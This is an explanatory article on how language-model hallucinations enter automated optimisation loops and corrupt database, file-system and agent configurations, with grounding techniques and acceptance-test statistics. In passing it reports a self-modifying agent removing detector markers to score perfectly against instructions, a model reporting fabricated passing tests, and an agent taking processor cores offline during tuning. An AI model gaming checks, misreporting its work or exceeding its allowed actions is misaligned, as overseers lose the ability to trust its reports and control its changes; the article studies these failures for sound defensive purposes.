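# How Language-Model Hallucinations Build Up in Automated Optimisation Loops and Corrupt System Configurations

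## The optimisation loop and the errors that can enter it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code. Engineers now use language models to tune databases and storage systems, and to rewrite the prompts, code and memory of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, search the web or call other software over many steps. They usually do this in an optimisation loop: a model proposes a change to a system, other software tries the change, an evaluator scores it, and a rule called the acceptance test decides whether to keep it. One pass through the loop is a round. The evaluator may be a benchmark, a measurement on the real system or another model acting as judge. The configuration is everything the loop can change and keep, such as parameter values, prompts, code, tool definitions, dependency lists and stored rules.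 The best configuration so far is the incumbent, which is replaced when a proposed change passes the acceptance test.

Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact. In an optimisation loop, these statements can be about the system, the evidence or the model's own actions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A person who reads a wrong answer in a chat can discard it, but an optimisation loop may run for days with little or no human review. During that time, a false statement can lead to a change that becomes part of the configuration, and later rounds can build on it.

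### Why people run these loops

The loops find improvements that nobody had time to look for. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the same program overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

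An agent can also modify itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own code for 80 rounds. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gain came from better tools and working procedures. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents improved all three public training recipes they started from, with no human intervention during the search.

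These cases all use a measurement that does not depend on the proposing model's opinion, such as training time or the number of coding tasks solved. Karpathy says such a loop needs a metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Many goals that companies care about, such as a useful market report, have no such metric.

### A loop with a model as its evaluator

*A Multi-AI Agent System for Autonomous Optimization of Agentic AI Solutions* (Yuksel, Castro Ferreira et al., 2025) presents a loop for softer goals like these. The loop rewrites teams of agents that do market research, draft outreach emails or compose LinkedIn posts. Its inputs are the initial code, a list of criteria, an improvement threshold ε and a maximum number of rounds. The algorithm works as follows.

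1. Run the initial code, score its output, and make it the incumbent, with score S_best.
2. Have a model evaluate the incumbent's output in words.
3. Generate hypotheses from that evaluation about what would improve the output.
4. Have a "modification agent" apply the hypotheses to the incumbent's code, which yields a new variant.
5. Run the variant and score its output, which gives S_new.
6. If S_new is higher than S_best, make the variant the incumbent, set S_best to S_new and save the variant to memory.
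7. Stop if the difference between S_new and S_best is smaller than ε, or if the rounds have run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

The evaluator is Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model with about three billion parameters. It rates the output for clarity, relevance, depth of analysis and actionability, along with measures such as execution time and success rate. A language model also derives the criteria by reading the code of the system being improved. Human revision of the criteria is optional.

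As printed, Step 7 contains a mistake. Suppose the incumbent scores 0.70 and a variant scores 0.85. Step 6 accepts the variant and sets S_best to 0.85. Step 7 then compares 0.85 with 0.85, and the loop stops because the difference is zero. For any positive ε, a loop implemented as printed therefore ends at its first accepted change and reports that variant as the best. After a rejection, it continues only if the variant scored worse than the incumbent by at least ε. The accompanying text refers to improvement between iterations, so Yuksel and colleagues presumably meant to compare the new score with the old incumbent's, and the software they ran may well do so.

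Other loops use different rules for keeping changes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that commits a change if it beats the incumbent's measured accuracy and discards it otherwise. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every variant that compiles and can still edit code, rather than keeping a single incumbent. It picks the parents of later variants partly by score, so a weak variant can still have descendants.

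### One round from the appendix

Yuksel and colleagues describe one round in full, for a team of agents that looks for markets for a new product. The hypotheses sound sensible: one agent should specialise in identifying markets, with two search tools, and another in consumer needs, with a web-scraping tool. A new "Market Confirmation Task" should also validate and compile their findings to make the final report accurate.

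The entry for the validation task reads "Tools: None". The revised workflow assigns the task to a general Market Research Agent, but the detailed report assigns it to the Market Identification Specialist, which had also picked the markets. The specialist has search tools, but the task description doesn't tell it to use them again, so validation appears to mean rereading what the agents have already written.

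The round ended with a comparison of the incumbent's and the variant's outputs. The incumbent had named two markets, Indian consumer e-commerce and sustainable steel. The variant had named seven: health and fitness, sustainable products, smart home, elderly care, pet care, remote work and educational technology. The variant won under all five headings of the comparison, nearly always because its scope was broader. It was judged "more comprehensive" and "more complete", and its insights more actionable "due to its broader scope". The system then saved the variant as the new incumbent.

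Nothing in the recorded round checked the seven markets. The agents that gathered the material had search tools, so the markets may rest on good evidence, but seven invented markets written up in the same format could have won the same comparison. The new list also does not include either of the incumbent's two markets by name. If those two were sound, the change caused a regression (a loss of performance on something that worked before), which would not show up in a count of markets.

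Yuksel and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations. They write that language models used for feedback, hypotheses and evaluation may introduce inaccuracies, and that the agents cannot notice a missing criterion on their own.

### Five points of entry

An error is easier to locate when the round is divided into more steps than "propose, test, keep". In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate the execution of a task from feedback, candidate updates, selection and commitment. Feedback on a run leads to a set of candidate updates. A selection policy picks one of them, or none, and a commitment step then writes the choice into the agent's lasting state. In their model, selection takes two separate inputs: û, the current evaluator's estimate of usefulness, and c, the safety and authorisation evidence that a change needs before commitment. They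 summarise this as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". The algorithm of Yuksel and colleagues uses its score as û but has no c, and one comparison both selects the variant and commits it.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates proposing, evaluating, committing and serving, and identifies the commit stage as the point where a local fault becomes a lasting one. A model's own statements can enter such a cycle at five points: the diagnosis, the proposal, the report of what was run, the score, and the record for later rounds.

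The diagnosis is the model's account of what is wrong with the incumbent. In the algorithm above, the hypotheses come from the written evaluation of the incumbent's output. If that evaluation misdescribes the output, the hypotheses address a problem that does not exist. Better data makes this error less likely but does not rule it out. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* read scores, runtimes and crash summaries that come from the measuring software, but the model still has to explain why a run was slow.

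A proposal contains claims about the system and how a change will affect it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, names two ways such claims can go wrong. In a capability hallucination, the agent believes that a tool can do something it cannot, or invents an interface that does not exist. In a parameter hallucination, it presents made-up values, such as identifiers or web addresses, as real. A proposal whose justification depends on a hallucination is a false proposal, even if the score improves. The usual countermeasure is grounding, which ties a proposal to an outside source such as a manual, a schema or a query to the live system.

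Errors can also enter when the agent reports what it ran. Zhang and colleagues found that when the input to their agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grew very long, the model tended to write out a tool call and its result as plain text instead of making the call. In one log, it reported that six software tests had all passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none of them, and it explained the speed by saying that the tests only simulated the real database program. *Agent-Diff* distinguishes an agent that claims an action it never took from one that claims success when the evidence shows failure. This log contains both a fictitious test run and an unverified claim of success.

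Automated research systems show the same weakness in finished papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve experiments failed during execution, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. That count doesn't separate ordinary mistakes from hallucinations, so fewer than four manuscripts may contain hallucinated numbers. The same paper cites an audit by Luo and colleagues in which judges who had only the manuscript identified flawed work with 53.7% accuracy, on a balanced set where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when judges had the workflow files.

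The score is a model's statement only when a model does the scoring, as Llama 3.2-3B does for Yuksel and colleagues. One partial safeguard is to separate the judge from the proposer. *EPOCH* (Liu, Li and Srikanth, 2026) describes a protocol in which an "Investigator" forms hypotheses, an "Executor" implements them and a "Reviewer" accepts or rejects the result. On tasks with separate evaluation data, the Investigator works only from the training data. The separation of roles stops a model from marking its own work, although a Reviewer that is itself a language model can still be wrong about the facts. The evaluation data also affect which changes survive, so they are not held out in the strict sense, which requires test tasks that the loop never sees while it proposes and selects changes.

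The last step of the loop is recording the result. After each experiment, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent adds the measured result and a short interpretation to a research log, which it must read at the start of every session. The result comes from the training run, but the model writes the interpretation itself. When the agent discards a change, it reverts the code but keeps the log entry. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a company post by Sakana AI about its self-rewriting agent, reports that a faked test log became part of the model's context, and the model later treated its code changes as having passed. Bad records can also lead to error reproduction, in which an old error reappears in a newly written rule because it shaped the records the rule is based on.

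The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) reports that an agent's hallucinations can arise in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication, and can pass through several steps before anything visibly goes wrong. It is therefore hard to tell from a bad final result where the false statement entered.

### Telling hallucinations from other failures

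Not every bad change starts with a hallucination, and different causes need different remedies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that works well for optimisation loops. Whoever judges the output first chooses a reference world W, which may be a document, a database or a running program, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown with respect to W and P, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In an optimisation loop, W would be the real system, its documentation and the trace of commands that actually ran. The seven markets count as unknown under this definition because the appendix gives no reference for judging them.

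The definition also distinguishes "X is true" from "X is likely true", which matters because optimisation loops depend on guesses. If a model tuning a database writes that a larger cache will probably shorten response times, and they get longer, that is a failed hypothesis, which the loop is designed to detect, rather than a hallucination. But if the model writes that the manual recommends a particular cache size when the manual contains no such advice, that is a hallucination even if response times improve.

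Hypotheses often fail even when the model has not hallucinated. Safdar and Saadeldin gave one model every research role, from proposing to record-keeping, for about a hundred experiments over ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition network. Depending on the phase, between 12% and 38% of its hypotheses improved on the current best design. A high rejection rate is therefore not, by itself, a sign of hallucination. It helps to make the model commit itself before each experiment. Safdar and Saadeldin required each hypothesis to cite a concrete earlier result or to declare itself an extrapolation. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) requires its proposer to state an expected mechanism and a numerical failure prediction before each run, so that the result can be evidence against the stated mechanism as well as the change.

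Gaming the score is another kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop itself from inventing tool calls. Their detector placed special markers around real tool use and searched the model's plain text for imitations of them. Over 150 rounds, one variant reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as stripping invented tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. The agent did not have to state anything false to change the code so that the score no longer measured invented tool calls. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they saw more gaming when they left them visible.

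Sakana AI's post counts the faked test log as reward hacking too, and the distinction between hallucination and reward hacking is not always clear. For an operator, the practical difference is how each is detected. A trace of executed commands shows that a test never ran, but not that a detector was disabled. Sakana AI caught the disabled detector because the system keeps a traceable history of every change to the code.

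In deliberate poisoning, an adversary introduces the error by tampering with something the loop reads. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies this in self-modifying coding agents, where the attack comes through poisoned benchmarks. Hallucinations can arise without an adversary, but both kinds of error can end up in the same stored rule or tool.

Finally, models can degrade when developers repeatedly train them on their own output, which changes their weights, the numbers that training sets. Lin, Deng and colleagues distinguish this from editing prompts, memory and tools, and note that nobody can precisely undo a change to weights, whereas edits to text are discrete and reversible. In all the loops described above, the model that proposes the changes stays fixed, so an adopted error sits in text or code. An engineer can read it and attempt a rollback to an earlier configuration.

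## False proposals and what external knowledge does about them

When an optimisation loop tunes a database, a file system or an operating system, most of its proposals change parameters, which are named settings that control things like cache size or how many requests can run at once. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Database Configuration Debugging using Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, count 1,012 parameters in MySQL 8.0 alone. Each proposed change relies on claims about the parameter, such as what the parameter does, which unit it uses and which values it accepts. A model can get any of these wrong and still write a convincing justification.

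### What models get wrong

The simplest error is to recommend a parameter that does not exist. Chen and colleagues tested six language models on questions about misconfigured databases and found that the models, including GPT-4, often invented parameters. Coding agents make a similar error when they invent names of software packages.

Models also misdescribe parameters that do exist. *STELLAR* (Egersdoerfer, Carns and colleagues, 2025) asked three leading models about statahead_max, a parameter of the Lustre file system, which spreads data over many servers in a supercomputer. All three gave the wrong maximum value, and GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave flawed definitions.

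Mistakes with units are harder to spot. PostgreSQL measures shared_buffers, the memory for its main cache, in blocks of 8 kilobytes. *MCTUNER* (Yan, Xi and Hou, 2025) calculates the permitted maximum on a machine with 128 GB of memory as 16,777,216 blocks. If a model gave 4096 as a figure in megabytes but left out the unit, PostgreSQL would accept the value and create a cache of 32 MB instead of 4 GB. *StorageXTuner* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists confused units and exceeded memory budgets among the common mistakes of its tuner, which uses language models to configure storage engines such as RocksDB and MySQL's InnoDB.

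Some limits depend on other parameters. In Lustre, the read-ahead limit for one file can be at most half of the overall read-ahead limit, which can be at most half of the machine's memory. Lowering the overall limit can therefore invalidate a per-file limit that was valid a round earlier.

A claim can also be true of one version and false of the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large Language Model Good at Database Knob Tuning?*, asked GPT-4o for the ten most important parameters of MySQL 5.7. Both its list and a human expert's included query_cache_size. MySQL 8.0 removed the query cache, and a server of that version won't start if its configuration file still sets that parameter. The database TiDB also adjusts its defaults to the hardware, so the default a model gives may not be the one in use.

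Finally, a model can be wrong about why the system is slow. In one set of suggestions that Li and colleagues print, the model points to a MySQL counter that is at zero, meaning that the database has not read any data before it was needed, and recommends changing the threshold that triggers reading ahead. That may be right, but if the counter is zero because the workload rarely reads data in sequence, the change would do nothing.

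### Why these errors happen

One cause of false proposals is a lack of training data. Egersdoerfer and colleagues argue that manuals and forum discussions about a specialised file system make up so little of a model's training text that it never learns the details reliably. Li and colleagues provide a rough test of this idea. They ran the same seven models on PostgreSQL, which dates from 1996, and on TiDB, which dates from 2017 and has far less written about it. Every model's first proposal beat the default configuration on PostgreSQL, but on TiDB three of the seven fell below the default of 164 transactions per second, with GPT-4o the lowest at 111.

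Thin documentation may not fully explain the errors on TiDB. TiDB's self-adjusting defaults are harder to beat than PostgreSQL's fixed ones, and GPT-3.5's first proposal also fell slightly below the default on MySQL, one of the best-documented databases. After receiving measurements from their own proposals, all seven models beat the TiDB default, and GPT-4o reached 218 transactions per second.

Software also changes faster than the text about it. Lin and colleagues ran RocksDB on a random-write workload and found that its throughput with default settings rose from 47,600 operations per second in version 5.7.1 to 234,000 in version 8.8.1. Their tuner improved on the old default by 165% but on the new one by only 5%. Advice written for the old version could therefore be sound and still improve the new one very little.

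Even a model that knows the relevant facts may not use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking in their training data, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In another test, with 2,925 questions about similar scientists, models often chose the wrong person, although they answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately.

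Hu and colleagues express the problem as a ratio. Let z be the prompt, y* the correct answer and y_s the tempting one. Let π(k, t) be how often the training data pairs a cue k with a task t, with a star for the correct pairing and the letter s for the tempting one. Then, approximately,

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≥ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)].

If the tempting pairing is common enough in the training data, the ratio exceeds one and the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two cues, so it describes only the worst case. Hu and colleagues did not test configurations, but similar errors can arise in tuning. "Slow reads" and "more read-ahead" probably occur together often in training text, so a model may recommend more read-ahead even when the workload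 described in the prompt consists of tiny files.

A loop that requires a change in every round rewards guessing, much like the training that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucinations. Li and colleagues asked each model for ten starting configurations. Some answers were duplicates, so they kept sampling until they had ten different ones, which they gave to a conventional optimiser. The optimiser's final result was 17% to 19% lower with the sets from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus than with random starting points. Li and colleagues blame the similarity of the configurations, which changed only a handful of the 20 available parameters.

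Asking the model for more varied proposals can also lead to more errors. Lin and colleagues found that most errors in their tuner came from changes to parameters that earlier rounds had not touched, where the model mixed up permitted words or used options from another version. A loop that keeps requesting proposals after it has exhausted the familiar parameters pushes the model towards those where it makes most of its mistakes.

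### What the system does with a false proposal

Some false proposals stop the run at once with an error, because the system doesn't recognise the name or the value is out of range. This wastes a round but leaves little doubt that something was wrong. Lin and colleagues measured how often this happened as they added information and components one by one to their RocksDB tuner.

| Added to the tuner, cumulatively | Invalid configurations | Operations per second |
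|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 56% | 65,908 |
| Workload measurements | 41% | 87,664 |
| Hardware details | 38% | 98,470 |
| Tree search over earlier trials | 22% | 161,847 |
| Fixed insights from past tuning | 18% | 185,542 |
| Insights updated after each trial | 10% | 247,257 |
| Validation | 0% | 246,352 |

Giving the model more evidence and a more orderly search cut failures from 56% to 10%. Validation removed the rest, but throughput stayed about the same. The resulting figure of zero seems to cover only configurations that reached the system, not everything the model wrote. In a separate comparison, Lin and colleagues report 0.017 invalid configurations per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the complete tuner, or about one per 59,000 tokens. The model presumably still made invalid proposals that the checks caught.

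These percentages leave out some false proposals. Lin and colleagues count syntax errors, unrecognised options and failed runs, but they treat a proposal with a made-up justification and a legal value as valid.

Other proposals appear to succeed although the system never uses the new value. Many database parameters take effect only after a restart, which is why both Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues restarted the database for every new configuration. A loop that skips this step measures performance under the old value and records it under the new one. If the score rises through random variation, the model receives false evidence that the change helped.

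A parameter change can also take effect without making a difference. Li and colleagues consulted a human expert who chose max_connections as one of the ten most important parameters, but they point out that raising it does nothing once the limit exceeds the number of connections the workload needs. A setting based on a false claim about such a parameter can stay in the configuration for a long time because no measurement contradicts the claim.

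The most serious errors trigger no warning and cause harm that the score doesn't capture or that appears later. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Memcached, a program that keeps data in memory for quick access. A conventional optimiser, without a language model, set the processor's minimum performance to 70% and its maximum to 10%. The 99th-percentile latency, the response time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose from 1.4 to 15 milliseconds, but a loop that scored only throughput would have recorded a drop of less than half a percent.

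The damage can also outlast the setting that caused it. On the search engine Xapian, the conventional optimisers built up a queue of requests that did not clear within the session, even after they switched settings. Measurements in later rounds then reflect the earlier mistake, and a model given those measurements may attribute the effects to whichever parameter it changed last.

An agent with a general command line has even more ways to cause such harm. In database tests, Liargkovas and colleagues saw one agent take processor cores offline, rewrite the disk scheduler's settings and let Linux hold much more unwritten data in memory. In their own tuner, TuxBot, they replaced the command line with a fixed set of approved parameters.

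### How STELLAR grounds its proposals

STELLAR, which Egersdoerfer and colleagues built to tune the Lustre file system, combines Lustre's manual with measurements of the application. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The manual has more than 600 pages, and models tend to overlook details in the middle of very long inputs, so STELLAR retrieves only the passages about one parameter at a time.

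The preparation takes place once, before any tuning.

1. Split the manual into passages of 1,024 tokens and index them by meaning.
2. List the parameters that the running file system exposes as writable.
3. For each one, search the index with the question "How do I use the parameter [parameter name]?" and retrieve about 20 passages.
4. Have GPT-4o decide whether these passages are enough to define the parameter's purpose and valid range. If they are, it writes a description. If not, STELLAR drops the parameter.
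5. Where a limit depends on memory size or on another parameter, have GPT-4o write it as a formula, which STELLAR later evaluates with the machine's real values.
6. Remove on/off parameters, and have GPT-4o pick those of the rest that are likely to matter for performance. For Lustre, this leaves 13.

STELLAR removes the on/off parameters because they usually involve a trade-off that the user should decide. Turning off Lustre's checksums, for example, speeds up data transfers but removes a protection against corrupted data.

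Tuning starts with a run of the application under the default settings. The tracing tool Darshan records how the application reads and writes files, and an Analysis Agent writes and runs code to summarise the trace. A Tuning Agent then reads the summary, the hardware details and the parameter descriptions. It can ask the Analysis Agent a further question, test a new configuration with a written reason for each value, or stop and explain why further tuning would not help. The option to stop means the agent does not have to invent another change when it has run out of good ones.

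At the end of a run, the Tuning Agent writes down what it has learned as rules. Each rule contains a parameter, a recommendation and the file access pattern it applies to. If a new rule contradicts an old one for the same parameter and pattern, STELLAR's instructions are to delete both, since nobody can tell which is right. If the two rules differ only slightly, the agent keeps both as alternatives to try in later runs.

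Egersdoerfer and colleagues tested STELLAR on ten machines, five of them storage servers, and allowed at most five configurations per application. The best configurations ran up to 7.8 times as fast as Lustre's default settings and mostly matched those of a human expert who had the complete traces and practically unlimited time. On IO500, a benchmark that mixes several kinds of file access, STELLAR beat the expert. When it started with rules from earlier runs, its first guess improved significantly on four of the five benchmarks.

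The overhead is modest. A complete tuning run uses about 500,000 input tokens, most of which the provider can serve from a cache. Each decision takes a few seconds, much less time than an application run.

### Tuning without the manual or the traces

Egersdoerfer and colleagues removed the external knowledge piece by piece to find out how much it contributed. They used a single workload, which creates, reads and deletes about 200,000 files of 8 kilobytes in each of three rounds. With all the external knowledge in place, STELLAR's first proposal made this workload 1.58 times as fast as the default.

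Without the parameter descriptions, performance dropped sharply. The Tuning Agent identified that small files should each stay on one storage server, but it proposed a stripe count of -1 for their directory to "distribute the files more evenly" across all the servers. In Lustre, the stripe count sets how many storage targets a single file can be spread over, and -1 means all of them. The change would have made Lustre set up every tiny file on all the targets, which adds work for no benefit because 8 kilobytes of data still end up on just one of them. The manual's description defines the term correctly, and the agent did not make this mistake when it had that description.

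This experiment understates what the manual contributes. The valid ranges also came from the manual, but Egersdoerfer and colleagues left them in the prompt because, without them, most runs failed when the agent tried invalid values.

Removing the Analysis Agent did about as much damage. The Tuning Agent still had correct descriptions of all 13 parameters, but it no longer had information about how the application used its files. It increased the read-ahead and the size of data transfers, which can help with large files but not small ones. The resulting configurations were not significantly better than the default. Correct parameter descriptions are of little use without accurate information about the workload, so connecting a loop to the manual but not to the traces solves only part of the problem.

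Both results come from one workload that Egersdoerfer and colleagues chose because it was hard to tune. The effects could be smaller on easier workloads.

### What retrieved text does for database questions

Andromeda, a system built by Chen and colleagues, answers questions such as why an INSERT statement is slow, and names the parameters to change. It retrieves the five most similar items from a collection of manual sentences and past questions with known solutions. Past questions tend to describe symptoms and manuals tend to describe remedies, so Chen and colleagues trained the search model to match the two. When a live database is available, Andromeda also looks for unusual changes in its performance measurements.

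The table shows F1 scores on questions from two datasets. The F1 score combines the share of recommended parameters that were correct with the share of correct parameters that the model recommended. The maximum score is 1.

| Given to the model with the question | GPT-3.5, MySQL | GPT-4, MySQL | GPT-3.5, PostgreSQL | GPT-4, PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
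| A list of all real parameters | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Manual passages | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Past questions | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Both, with the trained search model | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Retrieval from both sources gave the best result in every column, but GPT-4 did worse with manual passages alone than with no retrieval. GPT-3.5 improved with the same passages, so GPT-4's drop is weak evidence that manuals confuse the model. Chen and colleagues note elsewhere that GPT-4 did not always follow the required output format, and they count badly formatted answers as failures, so formatting may explain part of the drop. The manual search in this comparison also used the untrained search model, which is poor at matching a symptom to a remedy.

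The scores are low even with full retrieval, partly because the test accepts only the parameters in the reference answer, and a database problem can have more than one solution. Chen and colleagues therefore also applied the recommendations to 100 MySQL problems that they could run. GPT-4 solved 43% of them alone, 63% with retrieved documents, 64% with performance measurements, and 76% with both.

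GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 here, with 79%, because it recommended more parameters per problem (4.85 on average, against 2.63) and so had more chances to include the right one. The success rate doesn't penalise unnecessary changes. A loop that keeps whatever solves the problem would also keep the extra changes, along with the false reasons for making them.

The manuals were not enough for human experts either. Two database administrators solved 42% and 38% of the problems with the manuals, and 54% and 46% with a search engine. With Andromeda, both solved 76% and took about half the time or less.

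### When a correct manual misleads

MCTuner, which Yan and colleagues built for PostgreSQL, takes information about parameters from the manual, web pages and the language model itself. For a parameter's description, it ranks the manual first, the web second and the model third. For the range of values worth trying, it gives all three equal weight, because the ranges in manuals are often too wide to be useful.

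Their example is random_page_cost, which PostgreSQL uses to estimate how much work it takes to fetch data from scattered places on a disk. A higher value makes the database less likely to use an index. The manual gives its range as 0 to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, the largest number the software can store. That is correct, but a tuner that searches this whole range will spend nearly all its trials on absurd values. The language model suggested a range from 1 to 10, and Yan and colleagues write that a value of 4 typically gives better performance.

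The manual is more helpful than this suggests, since 4 is PostgreSQL's default. The default is often a more practical guide than the range, but it isn't always the best choice. Scattered reads are much faster on a solid-state drive than on a spinning disk, so a lower value may suit a modern server better.

MCTuner combines the ranges by taking their intersection, which runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. Giving the sources equal weight therefore means that the narrowest range determines the result. For random_page_cost, the manual's range excludes nothing in the model's range, so between those two sources, the model's unsupported range determines the result. That works well if the model is right, but if it had given a range of 5 to 10, the tuner would never have tried 4, and no measurement would have exposed the mistake. Because a hallucinated range prevents the tests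 that could refute it, it is harder to detect than a hallucinated value, which usually gets tested at some point.

A safer design would start with the model's range and occasionally test values outside it, within the limits given in the manual. This requires some extra trials.

Yan and colleagues report that MCTuner beat the best competing tuner by up to 19.2%. On one analytical benchmark, the full stage that collects knowledge and selects parameters had a 12.1% advantage over a single unaided prompt. That stage also uses seven specialised prompts to score each parameter, so the advantage can't all be attributed to its ranking of sources. The full stage took more than six minutes to select parameters, while the single prompt took less than ten seconds.

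### Asking the live system

Instead of searching a manual, a loop can query the running system for its parameters. PostgreSQL's built-in pg_settings table, for example, shows each parameter's current value, unit, type, permitted range and default, and whether a new value is waiting for a restart. This information always matches the installed version. Checking proposals against it rules out invented names, catches many mistakes with units, ranges and defaults, and adds almost no overhead.

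Chen and colleagues put a list of real parameters into the prompt, and their results suggest how much this helps, although they did not query a live database for the list. On the PostgreSQL questions, the list raised GPT-4's score from 0.16 to 0.39, nearly the same as full retrieval. On the MySQL problems that they could run, it raised GPT-4's success rate only from 43% to 49%, compared with 76% for retrieval and measurements together. With a list, the model can choose among real names instead of recalling them, but it still has to work out which ones will solve the problem.

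TuxBot shows the same limit in an operating system. It tunes up to 41 Linux parameters while applications run, and its prompt contains their types, ranges, descriptions and current values. The model can reply only with changes to these parameters, and software then checks the changes. Liargkovas and colleagues gave every tuner in their comparison the same list, including MLOS, the strongest conventional optimiser. On the eleven workloads where no tuner caused a collapse, MLOS made performance worse than the default in a median of 28.8% of measurement periods, compared with 16.9% for TuxBot.

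Since the permitted values were the same, the difference probably comes from what the model knows about their meaning. Across all 13 workloads, TuxBot ended 72.5% above the default, for about $0.20 in model fees per session. But even when the model had real names, valid ranges and good general knowledge, about one period in six was worse than leaving the system alone.

The model also needs the right measurements. When Liargkovas and colleagues hid the application's response times and throughput from TuxBot and gave it only system readings such as processor load, the improvement fell from 72.5% to 31.9%. It was 16.2% when the only reading was the number of instructions the processor completes per cycle.

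A live system can't replace the manual, because it usually gives little information about what a setting is for. For random_page_cost, pg_settings gives the same enormous range as the manual. It therefore makes sense that STELLAR first takes the names of settings from the running file system, then their meanings from the manual, and then their effects from test runs.

### Where grounding fails

A search for relevant passages does not check versions unless someone adds that check. A question about MySQL's query cache will closely match a page from the 5.7 manual even if the server runs version 8.0. The simplest precaution is to index only the manual for the installed version and rebuild the index after each upgrade. Past questions are harder to filter by version because people often don't mention which one they use.

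Manuals also have gaps. STELLAR drops parameters with too little documentation, on the assumption that they matter less. This keeps the model from guessing, but STELLAR would never test an important parameter that was undocumented. MCTuner fills such gaps with web pages and the model's own knowledge, which gives the model more information but also lets unsupported claims back in. For a loop that runs without review, STELLAR's choice is safer because it risks missing an improvement rather than adding a false entry.

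A model can misread a correct passage or miss the conditions attached to it. For a slow INSERT statement, Andromeda retrieved a past solution that turned off MySQL's checks for duplicate values and for references to missing rows. This is reasonable during a single import of data that someone has already checked. But a loop that scores only speed would keep the change, and as a permanent setting it allows broken records into the database. MySQL doesn't examine those records when the checks are turned back on.

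Turning passages into descriptions can also introduce errors. In STELLAR, GPT-4o writes the descriptions once and the Tuning Agent relies on them in every run. If a description is wrong, the agent receives it as though it came from the manual. Keeping the original passage next to each description would at least let a reviewer compare the two.

Sometimes the source itself is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing correct parameters with incorrect ones in 10% to 50% of their past questions or manual entries. Andromeda's scores generally fell as the share of errors rose. In some cases, such as when the errors were in the manual entries for one set of MySQL questions, the scores hardly changed because the search still found enough correct material.

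That protection disappears when a model receives only one item. TuxBot can begin a session with a summary of earlier tuning runs on similar workloads. Liargkovas and colleagues tested this on three applications that were not in its memory. A summary of the three closest runs raised the final improvement over the default from 144.7% without memory to 202.9%. With only the closest run, TuxBot did worse than with no memory. Its results also varied little between repetitions, because the same misleading example steered every session towards the same weak settings.

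## Why a false proposal passes the acceptance test

Grounding reduces the number of false proposals, but some still reach the acceptance test. In most loops, this test compares only scores and does not check the model's reason for the change, so a false proposal passes whenever it scores higher. It can score higher by luck, because the metric leaves out the harm the change does, because a model misjudges the result, or because the score depends on a report of work that nobody did.

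### Lucky scores

Suppose an agent solves 70% of its tasks. A loop tries 20 changes to the agent's prompt and scores each version on 100 tasks. A model gives a confident reason for each change, but all the reasons are false and none of the changes has any effect.

Few versions will score exactly 70%, because some sets of 100 tasks are easier than others, and the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard error measures the typical size of this random variation. For a true pass rate p and n tasks, it is

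√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6 percentage points.

A single version is about as likely to score too low as too high. But the loop keeps the highest-scoring of 20 versions, and the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The version it keeps will therefore score near 78.6%, about 8.6 points too high.

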